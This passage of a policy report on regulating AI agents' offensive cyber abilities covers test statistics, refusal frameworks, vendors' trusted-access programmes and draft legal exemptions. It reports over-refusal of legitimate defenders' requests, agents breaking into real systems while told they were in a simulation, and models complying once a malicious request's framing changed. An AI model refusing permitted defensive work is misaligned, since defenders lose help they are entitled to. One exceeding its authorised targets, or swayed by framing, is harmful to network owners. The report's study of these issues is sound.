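| 26% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An agent that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts would fail ten out of ten about 60 per cent of the time, and the tester might then report that it could not do the task. An attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At the prices above, 59 attempts of 100 million tokens would cost between $47,000 and $236,000, which is a large expense for a university but a very small one for a company that trains such models.

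These figures hold only if each attempt is independent of the others, which often isn't true. An agent might average a 5 per cent success rate because it always breaks into a certain kind of server, which makes up one in 20, and never into the rest. Fifty attempts on a single server would then be no better than one, but one attempt on each of 50 randomly chosen servers would still have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. On a defended network, a failed attempt may also alert somebody who then blocks the next one. The 410 ExploitBench runs may not be independent either, because they involve only 41 different flaws.

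Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on *The Last Ones*, and the newer version succeeded in six of ten. If both versions were equally capable, a gap at least that wide would occur about 37 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. AISI had better evidence of improvement from the second range, which no model had completed before.

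### Setting a pass mark

The clause suggested earlier for server software would cover an agent that takes control of at least five of ten patched programs. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of taking control of each program will reach five 37 per cent of the time, and one with a 60 per cent chance will fall short 17 per cent of the time. With 100 programs and a pass mark of 50, these errors fall to about 3 and 2 per cent.

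More tests will not help much with an agent whose true rate is close to 50 per cent, because the result will still depend on luck. A rule could define a middle zone, say 40 to 60 successes in 100, in which the developer has to run more trials. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps testing where a result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. The regulator would have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because a developer free to stop at any time could stop after a lucky run.

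The amount of proof required could also depend on the consequence of crossing the line. If it is tighter security for the model's weights, one success in 50 attempts might be enough. If defenders would lose access, the regulator should show that the true rate is probably above the line. For a line at 50 per cent, six successes in ten attempts would not show this, because they are consistent with any true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. Outsiders can't check how the classified US benchmark handles any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

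A pass mark also has to match the wording of the threshold. Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document places a model in the upper cyber tier when it can carry out whole operations alone, with new offensive methods and "adaptive persistence". Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but says it is getting closer to the upper one. All four capability tests in the system card end once the agent has crashed or taken control of a single target, so even the highest scores cannot show whether the agent could stay hidden in a network and adapt to the people trying to remove it.

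### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

Anthropic's results separate finding flaws from exploiting them quite clearly.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz trials with at least a crash | OSS-Fuzz top scores | Firefox trials with a full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

Opus 5 and the two Mythos models find flaws equally often, so a threshold based on finding flaws would not separate them. But Opus 5 is much worse at exploiting flaws. A regulator who based the threshold on exploitation could restrict the Mythos models and leave Opus 5 available to defenders.

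Restricting agents that score high on exploitation would still deprive defenders of a useful tool. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to check that a flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both used it, reported that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and that this helped them choose which ones to fix. A high exploitation score is therefore evidence of defensive value as well as danger.

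Patching gets much less attention in these tests. Of the roughly 15 cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected, only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. It tests whether a model can turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. The benchmark SEC-bench tests both writing proofs of concept and repairing flaws, according to *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026). But a proof of concept may only crash the program, so SEC-bench does not directly compare patching with full exploitation.

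A better comparison would give an agent the same 100 flaws and the same budget for three tasks: finding each flaw, exploiting it and patching it. Patches are the hardest to score because a good one has to stop every variant of the attack without breaking anything else the program does, whereas an exploit only has to work once.

Suppose one agent exploits 60 of the flaws and patches 30, while another exploits 10 and patches 60. Restricting the second would hurt defenders much more than attackers. But a regulator should not subtract the patching score from the exploitation score, because a developer could then get under the threshold by training its model to patch better, without making it any worse at writing exploits. An attacker can also use an exploit immediately, while a patch protects nobody until people install it. The patching score is more useful for deciding how much access defenders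 should keep once a model's exploitation score has crossed the threshold.

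## Deciding which requests and which users get offensive help

A developer whose model crosses a cyber threshold can keep selling the model but refuse some requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or offer it only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Most large developers now combine the two.

Developers write a policy and train a model on examples of requests it should decline. They also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and can block them or pass them to a weaker model. Both methods require a rule for what counts as a bad request.

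### Sorting by topic or stated intent

The simplest rule bans topics, such as malware. It is easy to write, but it also stops people from getting an explanation of what a piece of malware does. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security newsletter, describes asking Claude Code to explain the installation script of a worm (malware that spreads by itself). The worm stole login tokens and targeted Claude Code's users. Claude Code refused and linked to Anthropic's usage policy and its programme for verified users.

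Even a finer list, such as the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, can group together requests that carry different risks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares two requests to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. The catalogue puts both under the same technique. Windows administrators do this fairly often, but few people have a good reason to do it on the network device, where an intruder is also harder to detect.

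Another approach relies on the user's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues showed how little this can reveal by asking three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to contain passwords, download them and delete the last day's access logs. All three refused when the request had an openly malicious introduction, but complied when the same request had a different one. The models also refused to collect content from websites that block automated visitors, although this would usually do much less harm than stealing passwords.

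When a user states a malicious purpose, that is useful evidence for refusing the request, and Anthropic blocks such requests even from verified users. But a harmless explanation, or none at all, is weak evidence that a request is safe.

### Rating what the answer would do

Linder and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI security company Irregular, propose judging a request by its technical content. Their experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them while ignoring any stated purpose. When two requests had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, the experts changed the rating system. They ended up with five dimensions:

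- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack that the answer would complete.
- **Offensive risk** combines the likelihood and severity of the harm, including how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
- **Technical complexity** is the expertise that the answer would supply. Help that a novice could easily find elsewhere adds little to what an attacker can do.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
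- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest users ask for this kind of help.

On the first dimension, checking a private program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. The contribution becomes "meaningful" if the user also asks for exploits for any flaws found, and nearly complete if the agent must then find vulnerable machines on the internet and attack them.

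In their framework, Linder and colleagues do not say which ratings should lead to a refusal. They give three sample policies and apply them to requests. One of the two requests in the table below concerns DNS, the system that translates website names into internet addresses. The other is for the model to change an organisation's network monitoring.

| | Review DNS settings and suggest stronger protections | Stop alerts about traffic to certain addresses |
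|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner, with about 3–10 years' experience | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | Quite uncommon | Quite uncommon |
| Most permissive policy | Answer | Answer |
| Middle policy | Answer | Refuse |
| Most restrictive policy | Refuse | Refuse |

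The most restrictive policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It excludes the DNS review, whose risk is rated medium, presumably because wrong settings can do damage. Linder and colleagues accept that this policy would block many useful defensive requests.

The most permissive policy, by contrast, could help attackers. The monitoring request is for a change that would let data leave outside business hours without setting off an alarm. An administrator might want this for nightly backups, but a thief would want it too. The ratings describe the action and can't show whether the user has authority over the network.

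The framework improves on the 2013 definition of intrusion software by counting defensive benefit openly, so critics can dispute particular ratings. But the ratings are still opinions. The experts disagreed, for example, about how much skill it takes to extract data from a file that holds a Windows network's passwords, and their estimates of how often defenders make a request depended on where they had worked. Linder and colleagues suggest using real data for frequency. They rated every request by hand, so a company would need to automate the process before using it at scale.

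A more serious limitation for agents is that the framework rates each request separately. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, many steps looked minor on their own. Linder and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor sequences of requests as well. They also suggest adding a dimension for whether the model explains an action or carries it out. A company could then allow advice about a live server but forbid its agent to act on that server.

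### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the students' work, so a refusal was usually a mistake. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. The highest refusal rate, 43.8 per cent, was for system hardening, which means changing a system to make it harder to attack.

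Promptfoo's *Defensive Refusal Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of AI security research, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B among the models. All three date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models. Students in a contest may also word requests differently from professionals. The comparison between wordings is more informative than the overall rates because it suggests the models reacted partly to vocabulary that attackers and defenders share.

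OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives newer figures for more advanced requests, including requests to combine exploits, bypass logins and gain greater control of a machine. It reports the share of these requests that OpenAI's models answered.

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, lower tier for vetted users | 2.0% |
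| GPT-5.5-Cyber, upper tier | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, upper tier | 95.0% |

The lower tier removed the separate filters but left the model's training unchanged. Removing the filters made almost no difference here, so the training must have caused nearly all the remaining refusals. OpenAI chose unusually risky tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.5 per cent refusal rate doesn't apply to defenders' requests in general. One task was a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts browser cookies, which a thief could use to take over someone's accounts. The answer rate also doesn't measure how many of the answers worked.

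Security professionals disagree about how much these refusals interfere with their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In July, users told CyberScoop that safeguards hindered defensive work but didn't meaningfully prevent it (*Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*). Eran Kinsbruner of the software security firm Checkmarx complained that OpenAI's tools would scan files on a user's machine but not code stored on services such as GitHub, where developers keep much of their work.

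The most specific account of a benefit comes from OpenAI's own announcement. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. Atkinson credited both better reasoning and fewer refusals, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changing the access rules.

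Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that refusals mostly slow defenders, because attackers can choose models with fewer restrictions. Scale Labs, part of the AI company Scale AI, says mistaken refusals slow incident response and worsen analysis under pressure. Both claims are plausible, but the competition study counted only refusals, not the resulting delays. Nobody in these accounts measured how many flaws went unfixed because a model refused to help.

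### Why most blocked requests are good ones

Even an accurate filter can block far more defenders than attackers. Suppose a model receives a million cyber requests, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are malicious. The filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 19,980 good ones, so about 21 of every 22 blocked requests are good.

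The filter performs well by ordinary standards, but because malicious requests are rare, a small error rate on the other 999,000 requests produces many mistakes.

Now suppose the developer verifies some users and lets them skip the filter. These users send 80 per cent of the good requests and 5 per cent of the malicious ones. The filter blocks 2 per cent of the remaining 199,800 good requests and 95 per cent of the remaining 950 malicious ones.

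| | Filter for everyone | Verified users skip the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Good requests blocked | 19,980 | 3,996 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 950 | About 900 |
| Malicious requests answered | 50 | About 100 |

Verification lets through 15,984 more good requests and about 48 more malicious ones, or roughly 340 good requests for each malicious one. To help defenders as much without verification, the developer would have to cut the filter's error rate on good requests from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

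If answering one more malicious request does more than 340 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a legitimate one, the developer should keep the filter for everyone. That could easily be true of an exploit for a hospital's servers, but probably isn't true of help reading a suspicious script. A developer could therefore let verified users skip the filter only for some kinds of work.

Wrong refusals matter more for agents than for chatbots. An agent auditing a program may need 50 answers from the model to finish. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being a wrong refusal, the agent has only a 36 per cent chance of finishing without one. Real refusals probably cluster in certain tasks, so some audits would run smoothly while others stopped repeatedly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* adds that an agent often can't ask a person to clarify a request mid-task.

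### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

The calculation describes trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users cyber help that it withholds from others. OpenAI launched its programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April the company was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and offers two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

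| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as malware analysis, incident response and testing patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised security tests and vulnerability research |
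| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, and confirming and ranking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development and building attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |

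At the lower tiers, the companies mostly check identity. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant does this work professionally. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for reporting a flaw, or membership of an international body for incident response teams. A company's own testing team must provide proof of the company's security programme, the name of the team's leader, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It must also supply professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Both must run background checks on staff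 and control which outside addresses their machines can reach. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer. It reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government and sets no target time for those decisions.

OpenAI asks applicants about their security capabilities and planned work, and says that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. It also says that approved customers have the normal safeguards until an administrator switches on Daybreak for particular users or projects. Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the company's strongest cyber model, which it released to a small number of customers in November (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

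Some requests stay blocked for everyone. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, verification can unlock high-risk dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in an email to one applicant that ransomware development remains blocked after approval. Anthropic also bans mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

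Both programmes depend on records. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. OpenAI monitors use, and approval for Daybreak doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will keep no data. For a testing firm, these records could contain details of a client's unpatched flaws. The firm's contract may forbid it to share those details, and attackers would want to steal them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

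The checks show who the tester is, and sometimes that the tester has a sound procedure for getting permission, but not that the owner of a particular server agreed to a particular test. If a verified firm attacks the wrong server, though, the developer has the firm's name and probably a record of what happened. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a further safeguard, a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This could prevent accidents, but it depends on the researchers setting an honest scope.

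### Matching access to the defender

The strategy of giving defenders better access to AI's cyber abilities than attackers have is known as differential access. Restrictions are only part of it, because many defenders lack the money or staff to use a tool even when nobody forbids it. The strategy has three levels:

- **Promote access** suits low-risk abilities. Developers release them widely and may pay for defenders to use them or help them do so.
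- **Manage access** suits medium-risk abilities. Developers check users, give different groups different permissions and watch for misuse.
- **Deny by default** suits the most dangerous abilities. Only a few defenders get them, under strict security and constant monitoring.

The choice depends on the model and the defender. Developers should ask how securely an organisation could handle a tool, and how many other people depend on that organisation. Many people depend on a maker of widely used software, since one patch protects all its customers. A small hospital is important too, but it may have no security staff to supervise an exploit-writing agent. Under the strictest level, a government or trusted company could run the agent, test the hospital's network with permission, and give the hospital a list of repairs, so that the hospital benefits without holding the tool itself.

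Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar product, already on sale, in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers never instruct the model directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. A person has to approve each patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same terms.

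This gives a user far fewer ways to misuse the model, but the output is still partly dual-use. A list of flaws in a program helps anyone who wants to attack other copies of it. The developer therefore has to consider whose code a customer scans and how securely the customer keeps the results.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, want to separate offensive and defensive tools more completely. They expect attackers to build capable agents whatever big developers do. Such agents can be profitable even if most attempts fail, because trying another target costs little. Defenders therefore need agents that attack equally well, to learn which weaknesses criminals will exploit.

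One proposal is for developers to keep offensive agents inside audited cyber ranges and distil their findings into defensive agents for release. Distillation means training one model on another's output. For example, an offensive agent could attack thousands of copies of web server software. Developers could then pair each successful attack with a patch that stops it, and train a defensive agent on these pairs to recognise and repair similar flaws.

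Opus 5 matches the Mythos models at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, which suggests this separation may be possible. Still, a released agent that is good at finding flaws would help an attacker who had another way of writing exploits. Developers would have to test the defensive agent's exploitation skills before release rather than assume its training had left them out. They would also have to protect the offensive agent from theft, since the plan deliberately creates an extremely capable attacker and keeps it in one place.

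### Who gets left out

Independent researchers fare worst under the current programmes because neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for offensive work. At Anthropic, a bug hunter can get help confirming that a flaw is real but not, officially, with developing an exploit. As Dullien argued in 2015, confirming a flaw often requires a reliable exploit, so the two tiers often separate parts of the same job.

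The companies also differ in which models they offer individuals. Every Anthropic tier includes Mythos 5.2. Individuals in OpenAI's Blue tier get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but normal safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users on the Astra line too.

Large firms tend to get access first. OpenAI's early partners for GPT-5.6-Cyber included Accenture, Cisco, IBM and PwC, according to The Hacker News (2026). This makes some sense, because such firms protect many customers and have staff to secure their accounts. But if it continues, small testing companies will be competing against firms with much better tools. OpenAI's terms for participants also require a customer to cover third-party claims if anyone uses its access in breach of the rules, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. A large consultancy can insure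 against that more easily than a firm of three people.

Anthropic lets a small firm without an accreditation qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and one recent piece of evidence, such as a client reference. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to critical infrastructure operators, non-profit organisations and open-source maintainers. These measures address cost and paperwork, but the rule that keeps individuals out of the upper tiers remains. A company could admit individuals if an established software project or bug bounty organiser vouched for them, and give them access to a closed test environment instead of a model they could use against any server.

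Foreign defenders face a different obstacle. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic described the trusted partners on the June 2026 list as American organisations. Its conditions are less restrictive than that list, and applicants can use British testing accreditations as evidence. But the US government helps review applications for the highest tier, so an operator of a foreign power grid might reasonably worry about sharing details of the grid's weaknesses. License Exception ACE also treats buyers differently by country and type of organisation, but its rules are published, so a buyer can read them before applying.

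### Stolen accounts and agents that go too far

Attackers have a reason to steal verified accounts, because requests from those accounts skip the filter. If theft raised verified accounts' share of the 1,000 malicious requests in the earlier calculation from 5 to 20 per cent, 200 would skip the filter. The filter would miss another 40, so the model would answer 240 malicious requests instead of about 100. The number of good requests would hardly change, so the developer would see little in the totals to suggest a problem.

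OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy to another machine. If a user removes the key from their account, OpenAI can withdraw access. Someone who loses every way of signing in must use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours, and support staff can't speed this up. Customers can send API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses they have registered.

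Anthropic has concentrated on API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model. Defense Access customers must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use fixed keys at all. The higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys. These measures make theft much harder, but they don't stop a dishonest employee who logs in normally, so background checks and records of use still matter.

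An agent can cause harm even when its user is honest. OpenAI warns that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment, meaning that an agent may do things its user didn't intend, as in the break-ins of July 2026. OpenAI therefore encourages Daybreak users to switch on a review step that can block an agent's riskier actions. Verifying users doesn't prevent such accidents, so a trusted access programme also needs limits on the agent.

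### When the company has the last word

Both companies keep wide control over who can use their programmes. OpenAI's terms let it suspend a customer at its "sole discretion" without a refund. If it rejects an individual after verification, its support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and has a form for reporting wrongly blocked requests.

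OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told those users to apply again, but didn't promise to approve them. According to its safety overview, OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. A defender flagged by mistake might notice only that the model had become less helpful.

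The companies have good reasons to keep some of this power. They may need to close an account within minutes if someone is using it to attack a hospital, and detailed explanations of their decisions could teach attackers how the checks work. A defender rejected by one company can also apply to another, which limits the damage from a single bad decision.

If a law required verification and every company applied the same criteria or shared its list of rejected users, a researcher rejected by one company could lose access to all of them. Lawmakers could still let companies suspend accounts immediately, but require them to give at least a general reason within a few days and let someone outside the company review the decision. The reviewer could see the confidential evidence without showing it to the applicant. The deadline for the review would matter nearly as much as the right to it, because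 a small firm might lose a contract while it waited.

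## Writing defensive exemptions and testing a draft on real cases

A law that restricts offensive agents has to define which uses it exempts. Criminal law has had to do this for other attack tools since 2001, when states signed the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime.

### Purpose, likelihood and permission in criminal law

Article 6 of the convention requires states to punish people who make, sell or distribute programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime. According to the Council of Europe's commentary on the treaty, the drafters chose to judge a tool's primary purpose objectively and expected this to exclude most dual-use tools. They rejected a rule limited to tools designed exclusively for crime because they thought it would make cases almost impossible to prove. They also rejected a rule that covered every tool and relied only on the accused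 person's intent. Article 6 also requires that the accused intend someone to use the tool for an offence, and it excludes tools made for authorised testing or for protecting a computer.

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, added in 2007, covers programs "whose purpose" is to spy on or intercept data. It alarmed the security industry, and three people challenged it in the constitutional court: a manager at a penetration-testing firm, a professor and a Linux user. The professor taught with nmap, a program that maps the machines and services on a network, and let anyone download such tools from a home page. The professor knew that some students had misused them.

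The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) held that the developer must have intended the program for criminal use, and that this intention must be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or in how the maker advertises it. Suitability for crime is not enough, even if the program is especially suitable. That put nmap outside the section. The testing firm had also collected malware from anonymous hacker forums, some of which probably did have a criminal purpose, but the firm was not preparing a crime because its clients had agreed to the tests. The court dismissed all three complaints because none of the complainants risked prosecution.

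On this reasoning, section 202c would not cover a general-purpose agent, however good it was at hacking. It could cover a much weaker agent if that agent were advertised for breaking into other people's phones. This test is sensible for punishing people who equip criminals, but a regulator can't use it to identify which agents are dangerous.

British law gives more weight to likely misuse. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. Before the section came into force, the Computer Crime Research Center reported fears that "likely" could cover penetration-testing tools. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance to prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*, addresses some of these fears. Prosecutors must prove belief, not just suspicion, and possession alone is not an offence. They should consider what the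 tool does, whether many people use it legitimately, and whether the supplier thought about who would get it. A supplier who sends a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals is in a better position than one who posts it openly.

The sentencing cases in the guidance are very different from security research, so they don't help a tester who wants to know where the limit is. Lewys Martin pleaded guilty under section 3A and other sections over attacks that included flooding the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police with traffic. Another defendant wrote a program for such attacks and sold access to it, and it was used in 1.7 million attacks.

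"Likely" is also a poor test for AI companies because the chance that some customer will misuse the product rises with the number of customers. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a criminal. A firm with 50 customers has about a 0.5 per cent chance of supplying any criminals, while a company with 10 million customers probably supplies about 1,000. Read literally, section 3A would treat the larger company as believing that misuse is certain, even if it vets customers just as carefully. The guidance's question about widespread legitimate use would probably protect the company, but it would then depend on prosecutors' judgement.

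### Researchers whom nobody invited

None of these rules on tools protects someone who looks for a flaw in a live system without the owner's permission. A German court convicted a programmer in one such case, Modern Solution, according to heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties*. Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice (2024) then drafted a bill to separate security research from punishable conduct. The bill did not change section 202c because, as heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* explains, the ministry reasoned that preparing for lawful research would also be lawful.

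The reform is still pending. In *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026), the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computing society, complains that section 202c puts the burden on researchers to prove that their work is legitimate. In a separate paper, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026) points out that EU law now requires companies to report vulnerabilities, while German law deters outsiders from reporting them.

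The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that Britain's planned legal defence for researchers would be very narrow. It would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, could use the defence. They would have to carry out the tests personally, and the plans do not address whether testing with an AI agent would qualify.

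The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. That fear is reasonable if the defence is based on good intentions, which anybody can claim, but less so if it is based on conduct, because records can show what data an agent read, when it stopped and whether its user reported the flaw. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that tying the defence to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

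### Exemptions that software can check

A law on AI agents will affect most researchers indirectly, when a model refuses to help them. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten American state bills on frontier AI had a safe harbour for security research done with AI. The bills regulate developers. One of them, from Michigan, would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model, and a cautious developer might respond by making its model refuse anything that resembles an attack.

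An exemption is more useful to a developer if software can check some of its conditions. The conditions in this table are illustrations, not text from any law.

| Exempt work | Illustrative condition | What the agent or provider could check | How an attacker could pose as exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure | The exploit runs only on the researcher's own copy of the program and goes only to people who can fix the flaw | The test machine is sealed off; the report reached the maintainer's published security address | Report the flaw, then use it before the patch is ready |
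| Incident response | The responder works on captured malware or on the victim's own systems | The victim has confirmed the incident through a known contact | Break into a company, then ask for help "securing" its network |
| Authorised testing | The owner agreed beforehand to the targets, methods and dates | Each target displays a code that the provider issued | Forge a contract, or display the code on a stolen machine |
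| Published research | The agent explains or reproduces work that is already public | The publication exists and has a date | Publish an exploit anonymously, then cite it |
| Teaching | Exercises run on machines built for practice | The practice network has no route to the internet | Rebuild a real company's server as an "exercise" |

Proof of control over the target is the most useful of these checks. It could work like this:

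1. The provider gives the tester a random code that expires after a day.
2. The target's owner puts the code on each machine in the test.
3. The harness connects to each machine's numerical address, reads the code and allows attack traffic to that address only.
4. The harness checks again before any risky step, and stops if the code has gone.

The harness has to use the numerical address because an attacker could register a website name, publish the code under it, and then point the name at a hospital's server.

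The code proves that somebody controls a machine, but not that they have a right to it. An intruder who has broken in could display the code and get the agent's help to go further. The provider should therefore also contact the organisation using details it finds independently. Some industrial equipment cannot display a code, so its owner would have to confirm the test in another way.

No check can stop a researcher from reporting a flaw and then exploiting it. The 81-day wait for PHP's fix would have given a dishonest reporter plenty of time to attack. The disclosure exemption should therefore cover the testing and the report, but not any later use of the exploit. A provider could also keep the exploit on its own machines and let the maintainer run it there, if the researcher trusts the provider with an unpatched flaw.

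Incident response gets difficult when the investigation leads outside the victim's network. Entering an attacker's server to study a campaign is standard practice in the industry but a crime in Britain, according to The Record. CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026) reports that Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told MPs that the law puts defenders at risk for routine investigation. However, the server an attacker uses often belongs to another victim, and an agent can't easily tell. An exemption for agents should probably cover only the network whose owner asked for help and leave anything beyond it to the police or a court.

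The exemption for published research should cover explaining an exploit and running it on a test machine, but never running it on a stranger's machine. An attacker would then gain very little by publishing an exploit just to claim the exemption.

An exemption for teachers needs the same kind of limit. An exercise is safe only if the practice network is sealed. Telling the agent that the targets are imaginary is not enough, since the Claude models that broke into real systems had been told they were in a simulation.

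### Three drafts on ten cases

An exemption is easier to judge alongside the definition it modifies. The next three drafts are also illustrations, each based on a different idea of what makes an agent dangerous.

- **Technique draft.** A person needs a licence to use or supply an AI agent for finding unknown vulnerabilities, writing or running exploits, evading detection, or directing software on machines that someone has broken into.
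- **Capability draft.** A person needs a licence to use or supply an AI agent that can take control of at least 50 of 100 widely used, fully patched server programs, with no human help and for at most $4,000 an attempt.
- **Effect draft.** Nobody may use an AI agent to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator.

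The effect draft adapts the last condition of License Exception ACE, as printed in the eCFR. None of the drafts has any exemptions yet.

The cases use two imaginary agents, a strong one that takes control of 80 of the 100 server programs and a basic one that takes control of 10. "Caught" means the draft requires a licence for the act or forbids it.

| Case | Agent | Right result | Technique draft | Capability draft | Effect draft |
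|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit: a company has an agent list the flaws in its own program | Strong | Allow | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Allowed |
| Proof of a bug: a researcher runs an exploit on a private copy and sends it to the maintainer | Strong | Allow | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Allowed |
| Penetration test: the client has agreed in writing | Strong | Allow | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Allowed |
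| Patch generator: an agent triggers each flaw to check its fix | Basic | Allow | Wrongly caught | Allowed | Allowed |
| Uninvited research: an outsider confirms a flaw in a live website and reports it | Basic | Allow | Wrongly caught | Allowed | Wrongly caught |
| Botnet takedown: police with a court order remove malware from strangers' computers | Basic | Allow | Wrongly caught | Allowed | Wrongly caught |
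| Spyware console: a company sells one to an agency that it knows spies unlawfully on journalists | Basic | Restrict | Caught | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed |
| Old flaw: a criminal uses a published exploit on a hospital's unpatched server | Basic | Restrict | Caught | Wrongly missed | Caught |
| Found password: an agent on a harmless task logs in to another company's server | Basic | Restrict | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Caught |
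| Cryptography: a company releases a model that can find weaknesses in widely used encryption | Basic | Restrict | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed |
| **Errors** | | | 6 caught, 2 missed | 3 caught, 4 missed | 2 caught, 2 missed |

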